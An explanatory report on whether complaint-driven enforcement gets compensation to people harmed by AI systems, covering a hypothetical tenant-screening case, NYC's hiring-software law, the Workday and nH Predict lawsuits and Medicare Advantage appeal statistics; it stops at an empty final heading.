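# Whether complaint-driven enforcement compensates people harmed by AI

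## The steps between an AI harm and a payment

Complaint-driven enforcement applies a law only after a harmed person complains, appeals or sues. Much of private and administrative law works this way, as do many government rules on artificial intelligence. If an automated system wrongly turns down a job applicant, cuts off a benefit or charges a customer for something she never bought, the law may entitle that person to redress, meaning money, a correction or a new decision that puts the harm right, but she has to claim it. The state spends little under this design because no official has to look for harm, and people can drop matters they do not care about. It is hard to measure directly whether the design also compensates people harmed by AI, because AI-specific schemes publish so little about payments. Much of the useful evidence comes from older schemes in employment, banking and welfare,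 some of which involve no AI.

A harmed person can usually complain by one of three routes. She can report the firm to a regulator, which may investigate and impose a fine, though the fine normally goes to the state. She can go to a court or tribunal (a simpler, specialised court) if the law gives her a private right of action, which is the right of an individual, not only a public authority, to sue for breach. She can also appeal within the organisation that made the decision and then, in some sectors, go to an ombudsman, an independent body that settles complaints without a trial. Governments can use three other mechanisms instead of complaints or alongside them. In regulator-initiated enforcement, a public authority starts the case itself and may order the firm to repay everyone affected. Bonds and guarantee funds set money aside in case a firm cannot pay. Compulsory liability insurance,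 like that required of motorists, means an insurer can pay the people a firm or person harms.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and draws on public evidence dating from November 2023 to September 2025. Its researchers found a framework covering access to redress and remedy for AI in 58 countries (43%) and some government activity on the subject in 33 (24%). Frameworks existed in 78% of the European countries, a third of the African ones, and 21% of those in South and Central America, where the researchers found no government activity on redress. The European figure depends partly on EU-wide laws, which the index credits to each member state. The index also counts non-binding strategies and guidelines as frameworks, so having one does not show that a country has compensated anyone. People in countries without a framework may still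 be able to sue under ordinary contract or discrimination law.

### One wrong rejection

In a hypothetical case, Nadia applies to rent a flat. The letting agent uses a screening product that confuses her with another woman who has an eviction on file and gives Nadia a low score. The agent emails her to say that the landlord has chosen someone else. She rents a similar flat for £75 a month more, so the mistake costs her £900 over a year.

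To get the £900 back, she must first notice that something went wrong. The email does not mention a score, and people often lose flats for good reasons. If a friend at the agency tells her, she still has to work out which firm is responsible: the agent, the company that sold the screening product, or the data broker with the muddled file. She must complain in time, and the time limit may have started with the email, months before her friend told her. She must prove that she lost the flat because of the muddled file, when the agent can say that another applicant earned more. Then she must wait, perhaps for more than a year, without giving up, and win.

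If the court rules for Nadia, she must still collect the £900, because the ruling only gives her the right to demand it from the screening company. If the company has closed, or never had more in the bank than next month's wages, it is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay what it owes under a court order. Nadia then goes without the £900, however strong her claim. Such a company also has little reason to worry about losing in court, so liability does less to make it careful.

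### Five rates and one product

Nadia's steps reduce to five rates. The *notice rate* is the share of harmed people who realise that a system wronged them. The *claim rate* is the share of people with a possible claim who bring one; in the formula below it covers only people who have noticed, and it also absorbs those who cannot identify the right firm or who miss the deadline. The *share decided* is the proportion of claims that reach a decision or a settlement before the claimant drops out. The *success rate* is the share of decided claims that the claimant wins in whole or part, which ombudsmen call the uphold rate. The *payment rate* is the share of awards that somebody actually pays, in full or in part. Multiplying them gives the share of all wrongly harmed people who end up with some money:

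**overall compensation rate = notice rate × claim rate × share decided × success rate × payment rate**

Multiplying the rates works as long as each one covers the people who got through the step before. Published figures often cover a different group. A scheme may report its claims as a share of everyone harmed, in which case multiplying by the notice rate would count it twice. A published success rate covers all decided claims, including baseless ones, so it can understate how often people with good cases win.

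Now suppose that the same screening product wrongs 1,000 people, with invented rates at each step.

| Step | Rate | People remaining | People paid if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 40% | 400 | 80 |
| Claim | 25% | 100 | 128 |
| Decision | 80% | 80 | 40 |
| Success | 50% | 40 | 64 |
| Payment | 80% | 32 | 40 |

Thirty-two of the 1,000 people get paid, or 3.2%, although no single rate in the table looks scandalous. If heavy government spending on the later steps cleared the tribunal's backlog and ensured that every wronged claimant won and every award was paid, 100 people would get paid. The other 900 would still get nothing because they never filed a claim. The overall rate can never rise above the lowest rate in the chain. The last column shows that perfecting a step that already works for 80% of people adds eight payments, while perfecting the claim step adds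 96.

The rates also affect one another, which multiplying them does not show. If people hear that awards go unpaid, fewer will claim. If claiming becomes easier, weaker cases will come in, and the success rate may fall even as more people get paid. A high success rate may therefore reflect a fair tribunal, or it may mean that only people with very strong cases thought it worth claiming.

### Why people with good cases do not claim

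For somebody who weighs it up coolly, a claim is worth bringing only if

**chance of winning × award × chance of payment > cost in money, time and stress**

Suppose Nadia has a 60% chance of winning her £900 and, if she wins, an 80% chance of being paid. Her claim is worth 0.6 × £900 × 0.8 = £432. Claiming would cost her a £70 fee and twenty hours of her evenings, which she values at £15 an hour, for a total of £370. That leaves £62 to make up for a year-long dispute, and one short meeting with a solicitor would use it up. She would be sensible to drop the claim even though she is probably in the right. With a loss of £9,000 and the same odds, the claim would be worth £4,320 and she would be sensible to pursue it. Much of the cost of claiming is the same whatever the size of the loss, so people with small losses give up first.

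Most people, though, never get as far as this calculation. *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023* (Ames, Gallop and colleagues, 2024) reports on 10,324 interviews with adults in England and Wales about everyday problems. The interviewers avoided the word "legal" so that people's own ideas of what counts as law would not affect their answers. Half of the adults had met at least one such problem in the previous 18 months. Of these, only 11% had thought of the problem as legal at the outset, and 5% went to a court or tribunal. The Ministry of Justice's *Legal Problem & Resolution Survey 2023* infographic, based on the same interviews, gives a figure of 12% when ombudsmen and mediation are included. Half relied on self-help alone, such as an internet search or a talk with family, and 8% took no action.

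The reasons people gave fit the inequality fairly well. About one in seven of those who stayed out of court had considered going and decided against it, most often citing the cost of a lawyer (29%), the stress (28%) and court fees (25%). Those who had never considered court mostly saw no need for it (35%) or thought the problem too trivial (28%). Only 9% did not know that court was an option. Judging by these figures, a campaign to tell people about their rights would help some of them but would not remove the larger obstacles.

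Nearly two-thirds of the problems had concluded by the time of the interview, many of them presumably through a phone call or a refund that left no reason to sue, so the 5% is not a measure of injustice. Better evidence of failure comes from people who wanted help and went without. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, surveyed 17,688 people in 2023 and classed 32% of those with a legal need as having an unmet one. This was usually because they did not get professional help, and the most common reason was that they could find nobody able or willing to give it. In New Zealand, a Ministry of Justice survey released in October 2024 found that only 5% of cases led to an application to a court or tribunal. The Lawyer Mag's *Legal Needs Survey highlights gaps in access and support* reports that figure and adds that 22% of respondents eventually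 gave up, with consumer problems prominent among them. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025), a review of such surveys, reports the same pattern of people who do nothing, cope alone or ask a friend.

Businesses that sue regularly seem to reason more as the inequality suggests. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 17 law firms and 14 bulk issuers of money claims for a British government study. According to Legal Futures' *Court delays deterring clients and lawyers from bringing claims*, the probability of success mattered most to them. Court fees were not a primary factor, but delay put people off. A firm with a thousand claims can spread the fees and effort across all of them, while Nadia has only one claim.

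All these surveys ask people about problems they know they have had, so they miss problems that people never noticed. This limitation matters a good deal for AI.

### What AI adds

Nadia learned of her score only because she had a friend at the agency. When a human official treats someone badly, that person usually at least meets the official or gets a letter with a name on it. A score can affect a decision without the applicant knowing, and the refusal looks like any other. Even people who know about the system may not learn what drove its output. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) gives the example of an automated loan refusal that does not name the feature that actually caused it. That applicant has nothing specific to dispute.

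Secrecy about how a system works also makes harm harder to prove. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) follows 43 disputes over AI and algorithmic systems through news reports, court papers and official statements. In one of them, the state of Idaho cut people's home-care budgets using a formula that it claimed was a trade secret. The claimants switched to arguing that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won an order for a replacement system. Fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully put that system in place. Teachers in Houston faced similar secrecy about the model that rated their work.

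A harmed person also has to work out which company is responsible. A single product may combine one company's model, another's data and a third's software, and a fourth company may sell it to the customer. Hopkins and colleagues describe how each company can plausibly blame the next, while the harmed person is sent from one support desk to another. An update to the underlying model can also introduce errors into a product without the seller knowing. Their analysis covers the structure of the industry and does not count how often people get lost in this way, but the cases that Pi and colleagues collected include attempts to shift blame. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the decisions. The court rejected the argument, though the case remained unresolved. Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate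 legal entity responsible for its own actions. Even when such a defence fails, it can still help the defendant, because the claimant has to spend months answering it, which makes the claim less worth pursuing.

AI also tends to produce many small losses at once. Suppose a billing system overcharges 50,000 customers by £40 each. The firm has taken £2 million, but hardly any customer has lost enough to justify an afternoon on the phone. Because the errors are identical, a single ruling could settle all the cases if the law allows customers to claim as a group. Otherwise, each customer must decide whether £40 is worth pursuing alone. Pi and colleagues found that harms spread thinly over many people or firms were harder to contest than harms with an obvious victim and culprit.

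Payment can be hard to collect when the firm is abroad. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no European establishment and falls outside their jurisdiction. Such a company may be effectively judgment-proof even if it has plenty of money. A private claimant would probably do no better than these public authorities, which have legal departments.

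### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a general count of what happens after AI harms. It uses 1,060 entries from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation that volunteers maintain, drawing mainly on news coverage. The researchers used a sample of 200 incidents to list ten kinds of response, from public outcry to changes in the law. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, read each incident's summary and linked articles and mark which responses had occurred. To test the model, three people coded 200 incidents by hand, and it matched them 87% of the time on the kind of response and 79% on who had made it.

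By far the most common response was a public statement from the party responsible, in 51% of incidents. Somebody began legal action in 176 incidents (16.6%), and 65 incidents (6.1%) involved compensation. The sums ranged from €3,800, which a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur over autocomplete suggestions, to $10.5 million in relief from two background-check companies to people with inaccurate reports. Xiao and colleagues also report that 15% of incidents had some form of remedy, but they count fines, bans and prosecutions, which don't compensate the victim. Regulators and other government bodies imposed nearly all of these penalties.

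The 6% figure could be too high or too low as a guide to how often AI harms lead to payment. It may be too high because journalists write about dramatic cases in which the victim has noticed the harm, is angry and is willing to talk, and such people are much more likely than average to get paid. The thousands who never knew about a bad score are missing from the database. The figure may be too low because private refunds and settlements don't appear in the news, and some of the lawsuits were still running when the study ended. Some incidents may also have left no individual with a loss to compensate. The model's mistakes add further uncertainty, since its 13% error rate across all kinds of response is more than twice the share it was used to measure here.

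The larger problem is that the study counts incidents, while the overall compensation rate is based on people. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices, and the study counts this as one compensated incident, just as it does the Milan entrepreneur's case. The 6% figure doesn't show how many of the people affected by each of the 65 incidents were paid, or whether the payments covered their losses.

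## Hiring software in New York City: a law enforced on complaint

New York City adopted Local Law 144 in late 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. The law is meant to ensure that job applicants don't have to rely on luck, as Nadia did, to learn that software has scored them. Employers who let software choose between candidates must test it for bias, publish the results and tell candidates they are using it. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial hiring software. State auditors and two research teams have since checked how well employers and the city carry out the law, so there is better evidence on it than on most AI rules.

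### What employers must do

The law covers any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify people and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces judgement only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including a person's opinion. The law does not cover an employer who treats the score as one of several equal factors.

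The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the latest audit on their website, and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool, explaining what it assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree.

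The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies as long as it publishes that ratio.

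The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each repeat, with each day of unlawful use counted separately. At the top rate, one continuing violation would cost an employer about $547,500 a year. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant, which could greatly change the total.

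All of this money goes to the city. The law gives applicants no private right of action, and a candidate who correctly reports an employer receives nothing, so the payment rate is zero by design. At best, the law can help with the first step in the chain by letting people know that software judged them, so that they can consider suing under discrimination law instead.

### Two complaints in two years

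In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in that time. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's then commissioner told the City Council that it had not received many complaints and would continue its "education-first" approach. Mayuga also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law.

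The auditors tested whether complaints got through by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Staff did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. The official count of two complaints must therefore partly reflect the helpline's failures, and nobody knows how many real callers gave up after being transferred to the wrong agency.

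The department itself reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. They attributed the difference to the department's procedures. It had a formal workbook for such reviews and could call on the city's technology office, but it used neither in reaching its decisions.

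These 17 are possible breaches, and nobody has established how many would stand up in a hearing. The choice of companies probably makes compliance look better than it is. The department took the 32 from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company in the sample had therefore at least tried to comply, and the sample excluded employers that used a tool and published nothing, even those plainly breaking the law.

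In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking and more use of technical experts. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to investigate fully the possible breaches that the auditors had found.

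This may change under the city's new mayor, who has expanded the department's budget and staff, and Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission who became commissioner in 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, names algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is unclear how much of the extra capacity will go to Local Law 144, since pricing and subscription traps are also priorities.

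The City Council has also ordered a study of hiring tools' effects on employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026). A bill from May 2026 would create a city AI office with an online complaint portal. The portal should deal with the misdirected phone calls, but it would not help an applicant who doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

### Why a missing notice proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers about five months after enforcement began and searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

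The researchers could not tell whether any of the roughly 95% of employers with nothing on their websites was breaking the law. Such an employer may not use an automated hiring tool at all. It may have sent its notices by email, which is legal, or posted them somewhere the students did not think to look. It may also be using a tool without having heard of the law, or be holding back a finished audit because it fears the consequences. Or it may have decided that its tool is out of scope. Two employers can buy the same product and use it on similar candidates, and only the one that gives the score more weight than any other factor has to publish anything. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's view. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count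 the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, because a published audit with a poor ratio could attract a discrimination suit costing far more than the city's penalties. The audits that were published looked reassuring, with 96% of their 386 impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the tools are mostly fair, or that employers with poor ratios didn't publish their audits. The second explanation seems at least as likely, but the published audits can't show which is right.

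Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours over some 18 months and had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, though not all of them should have published an audit, because much of that software only stores and sorts CVs. A job seeker with a dozen applications to write is unlikely to do this much research. The city keeps no central collection of the audits, and some employers replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address, which removed the older figures.

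An applicant who did find an audit would learn little about her own case, since it reports averages for large groups, and it may not show much about her group either. For tools that give scores, the law has auditors compare the share of each group that scored above the median, but an employer may interview only the top scorers. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and that the tools' impact ratios could often fall below four-fifths after accounting for applicants with missing data.

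### Complaints that depend on the wrongdoer

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* has a complaints page where people can report an employer that used a tool without arranging the audit, posting the summary or giving the notices. But a candidate must first know that the employer used a tool, and she would normally learn this from the notice. An employer that ignores all three duties is therefore fairly unlikely to be reported, while one that sends notices but skips the audit gives candidates the information they need to report it. As a result, complaints will tend to lead the department to employers that partly comply rather than those that don't comply at all. This is a general weakness of complaints, and it also matters for redress ordered by regulators.

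Two complaints in two years would fit equally well with nearly every employer obeying the law or nearly every employer ignoring it. The department says it has no evidence of widespread breaches, but it had hardly looked for any. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), which two lawyers wrote for employers, similarly advises them not to mistake quiet enforcement for safety, because breaches often come to light only through structured reviews.

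The department could break the circle by asking employers what they use, but Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no proactive powers to investigate. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempts it. The department's review of 32 companies fits the auditors' reading better, as does its reply, which cited a lack of resources rather than a lack of power as the reason it waits for complaints.

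Newer state laws still rely on employers to disclose their use of AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated a failure to notify employees about AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices that name the tool and describe the data it analyses. Its legislators dropped an earlier proposal to make employers state the main reasons for an adverse decision. Rejected applicants there will know that software scored them, which is an improvement, but they will still have to guess whether the scoring was unfair.

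### Suing the software company

Rejected applicants can win compensation under discrimination law, but not under Local Law 144. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in a federal court in California in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used Workday's software. Mobley alleges that the software's AI features discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday still argues that it only supplies a tool, although that argument has already failed once in this case, as Pi and colleagues recorded in their collection of AI disputes.

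In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can join one lawsuit. Each person has to sign up, whereas most American class actions for damages include everyone affected unless they opt out. Workday had objected that its tools work differently for different employers and that the applicants had different qualifications. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the judge thought these differences did not matter at that stage because the applicants shared one injury, losing the chance to compete on equal terms. The approval was preliminary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard is low at this stage and that the court looks more closely once the two sides have exchanged evidence.

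Applicants aged 40 or over had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. They faced the notice problem again, because Workday did not want to disclose its customers, and in a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* the court accepted that disclosure could harm the company. Applicants therefore had to type in the names of employers from memory or old emails for an administrator to check. Still, more than 15,000 people joined. The comparison with New York's two complaints is rough, since the lawsuit is nationwide and could bring applicants money. But it suggests that a lack of people who felt wronged was not the reason so few complained in New York. In the lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers, with the court's permission, told people that they might have a claim.

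The plaintiffs have won most of the preliminary arguments. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to have the case dismissed, which mostly failed. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but the age claims were still pending in November. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge has also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. The applicants can no longer expect much federal help, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing the law on disparate impact,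 on which most claims of algorithmic bias depend.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anybody, and the applicants have received no money. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 at all. It also says the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. The judge may reject these arguments. But if the second is accurate, rejected applicants can tell little from the outcome about whether the software scored them, and Workday and its customers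 hold the records that would show it.

The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Mills reports that if Workday wins, the collective would split into individual suits, and each person would have to decide whether to sue alone. For most people, that probably would not be worthwhile. Suppose that 200 equally good candidates apply for a job paying $60,000 a year. A candidate the software wrongly screened out has lost a 1-in-200 chance of the job, worth $300 in first-year pay. No lawyer will take on a company the size of Workday for that. Someone the same software shut out of 100 such jobs has lost about a 39% chance of at least one offer, worth about $24,000, but she would have to prove what happened in each application. These sums are a rough measure of the loss, and a court could award more or less.

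In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, job applicants allege that Eightfold's software profiled and scored them without adequate disclosure, in breach of consumer-reporting law. Because their claim is about inadequate disclosure, they may not need to prove that the score was biased or that they would have got the job.

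## Health insurance denials in the United States: few appeal, most appeals succeed

Rejected job applicants in New York seldom learn that software scored them. American patients do find out when an insurer refuses to cover a treatment, because the insurer must notify them and explain how to appeal. The notice may not mention an algorithm, but patients know which company refused to cover which treatment. Some insurers must also report how many denials patients appeal and how many of those appeals succeed, so we can estimate the later rates in the chain for millions of people. These national figures cover all denials, whether made by a doctor, a clerk or software, so they do not show how often AI played a part.

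### From request to appeal

Medicare is the federal health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members now choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 99% of these members need prior authorization for some services. The insurer won't pay for those services unless it approves them in advance. Insurers mostly require prior authorization for expensive care, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, to hold down costs and avoid treatments of little value. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires it for far fewer services.

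After a refusal, the patient or her doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its denial, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. If enough money is at stake, she can then go to a judge who hears Medicare cases, an appeals council and finally a federal court. Patients whose insurer wants to end a nursing stay that has already begun can use a separate, faster process, in which an outside contractor reviews the decision. Acentra Health, one of these contractors, found that 90% of its appeals from nursing facilities came from Medicare Advantage members, who made up 48% of Medicare's beneficiaries.

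### The nH Predict lawsuits

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealth, makes a program called nH Predict. It compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she will need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate sued in November 2023, hoping to represent other members too.

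The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the program make decisions that belonged to doctors. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a company spokesperson who called the tool "a guide" and said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's projection. If so, a doctor could have signed every denial while the program in effect set the length of most stays. New York's hiring law has a similar problem because it depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

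The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer that had made no such promise might have had the whole lawsuit dismissed.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to 2017 on the development and use of nH Predict, staff incentives and the company's internal AI review board. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, the data and the program's rules. The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began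 using naviHealth and nH Predict.

Three years after the lawsuit began, no court has decided whether the program caused anyone to be wrongly denied care. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the judge to approve a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Potter notes that Humana, which used the same tool, faces a similar suit. Cigna is being sued over a different system that, according to the complaint, let its doctors reject about one claim a second.

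Since January 2026, the federal government has been testing AI for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape.

### 4.1 million denials in 2024

The 2024 figures come from reports that Medicare Advantage insurers send to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions and refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those in whole or in part. This gives:

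**4.1 million denials × 11.5% ≈ 470,000 appeals; 470,000 × 80.7% ≈ 380,000 reversals**

About 9% of all denials were reversed, and nobody appealed about 3.6 million of them. Some of the denials were correct, so 9% is not the overall compensation rate.

A new rule required insurers to post their 2025 prior authorization figures on their own websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These figures are not comparable with the 2024 data, so they don't show that insurers became much stricter in a year. The 2024 data count decisions across the whole market, while the 2025 averages cover six large insurers with 69% of members and leave out urgent requests, which insurers denied slightly less often.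 Most importantly, insurers only had to post percentages, so KFF weighted them by each insurer's membership instead of its number of requests.

The weighting alone can change the average denial rate substantially. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two had equal numbers of members, their average denial rate would be 8.5% weighted by membership but about 6.4% weighted by requests. The 2025 data also omit the share of denials that patients appealed, so the calculation above can't be repeated for that year.

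Neither set of data separates denials that involved AI from other denials. According to KFF, a bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they denied using AI.

### What about the denials nobody appealed?

The 80.7% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, and it may not hold for the rest. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, written for the American Medical Association, concludes that many patients who did not appeal would probably have got their treatment if they had. The "90% error rate" that the lawsuit attributes to nH Predict rests on a similar extrapolation, because it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Applying the 80.7% to all 4.1 million denials in 2024 would imply that 3.3 million of them were mistakes.

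However, patients and doctors do not choose at random which denials to fight. A doctor with a strong case and a full set of records is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal than one who thought the treatment was worth a try. Two reports from June 2026 by the inspector general of the federal health department offer some evidence for this. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) sets out their findings on three kinds of care after hospital:

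| Care requested | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% |

Appeals succeeded less often for services where more people appealed, as one would expect if people with the strongest cases appeal first. But these are only three services, and they differ in other ways, such as cost and medical criteria. The pattern is less consistent across insurers. In 2024, members of Kaiser's plans appealed only 1.6% of denials, the lowest share of any large insurer, and also had the lowest success rate, at 51%.

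A reversal also does not prove that the insurer's first decision was unreasonable. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, complained that the inspector general had ignored the context of denials, including missing documents. If the appeal supplies the missing document, the insurer may have been right to refuse at first and right to approve later. KFF suggests that an insurer that expects few appeals may also prefer to approve those it receives, because losing before the independent reviewer would hurt its public quality rating.

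The table below therefore gives a range instead of a single figure, using different assumed success rates for the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. A denial counts as reversible if the insurer would have overturned it on appeal, which is easier to estimate than whether the denial was wrong.

| Assumed success rate if appealed | Total reversible denials | Share actually reversed |
|---|---|---|
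| 0% | 0.4 million | 100% |
| 20% | 1.1 million | 34% |
| 40% | 1.8 million | 21% |
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 11.5% |

The first row would be right only if every patient with a good case had appealed, and the last only if the unappealed cases were as strong as the appealed ones. The 40% is roughly the appeal success rate for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where about a third of patients appealed, and the 20% is half of that. Under these two middle assumptions, appeals corrected between a fifth and a third of the reversible denials. Even if only one in ten unappealed denials was reversible, appeals would have corrected only about half of all reversible denials.

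The case for concern is strongest in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers 19 insurers' decisions about these facilities in June 2024. naviHealth processed half of the requests for admission and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers later overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict, because they concern admission and the program estimates the length of a stay. Patients appealed 18% of the nursing denials in the report, which casts some doubt on the lawsuit's allegation that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, though the lawsuit's figure may have a different base.

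### What a successful appeal delivers

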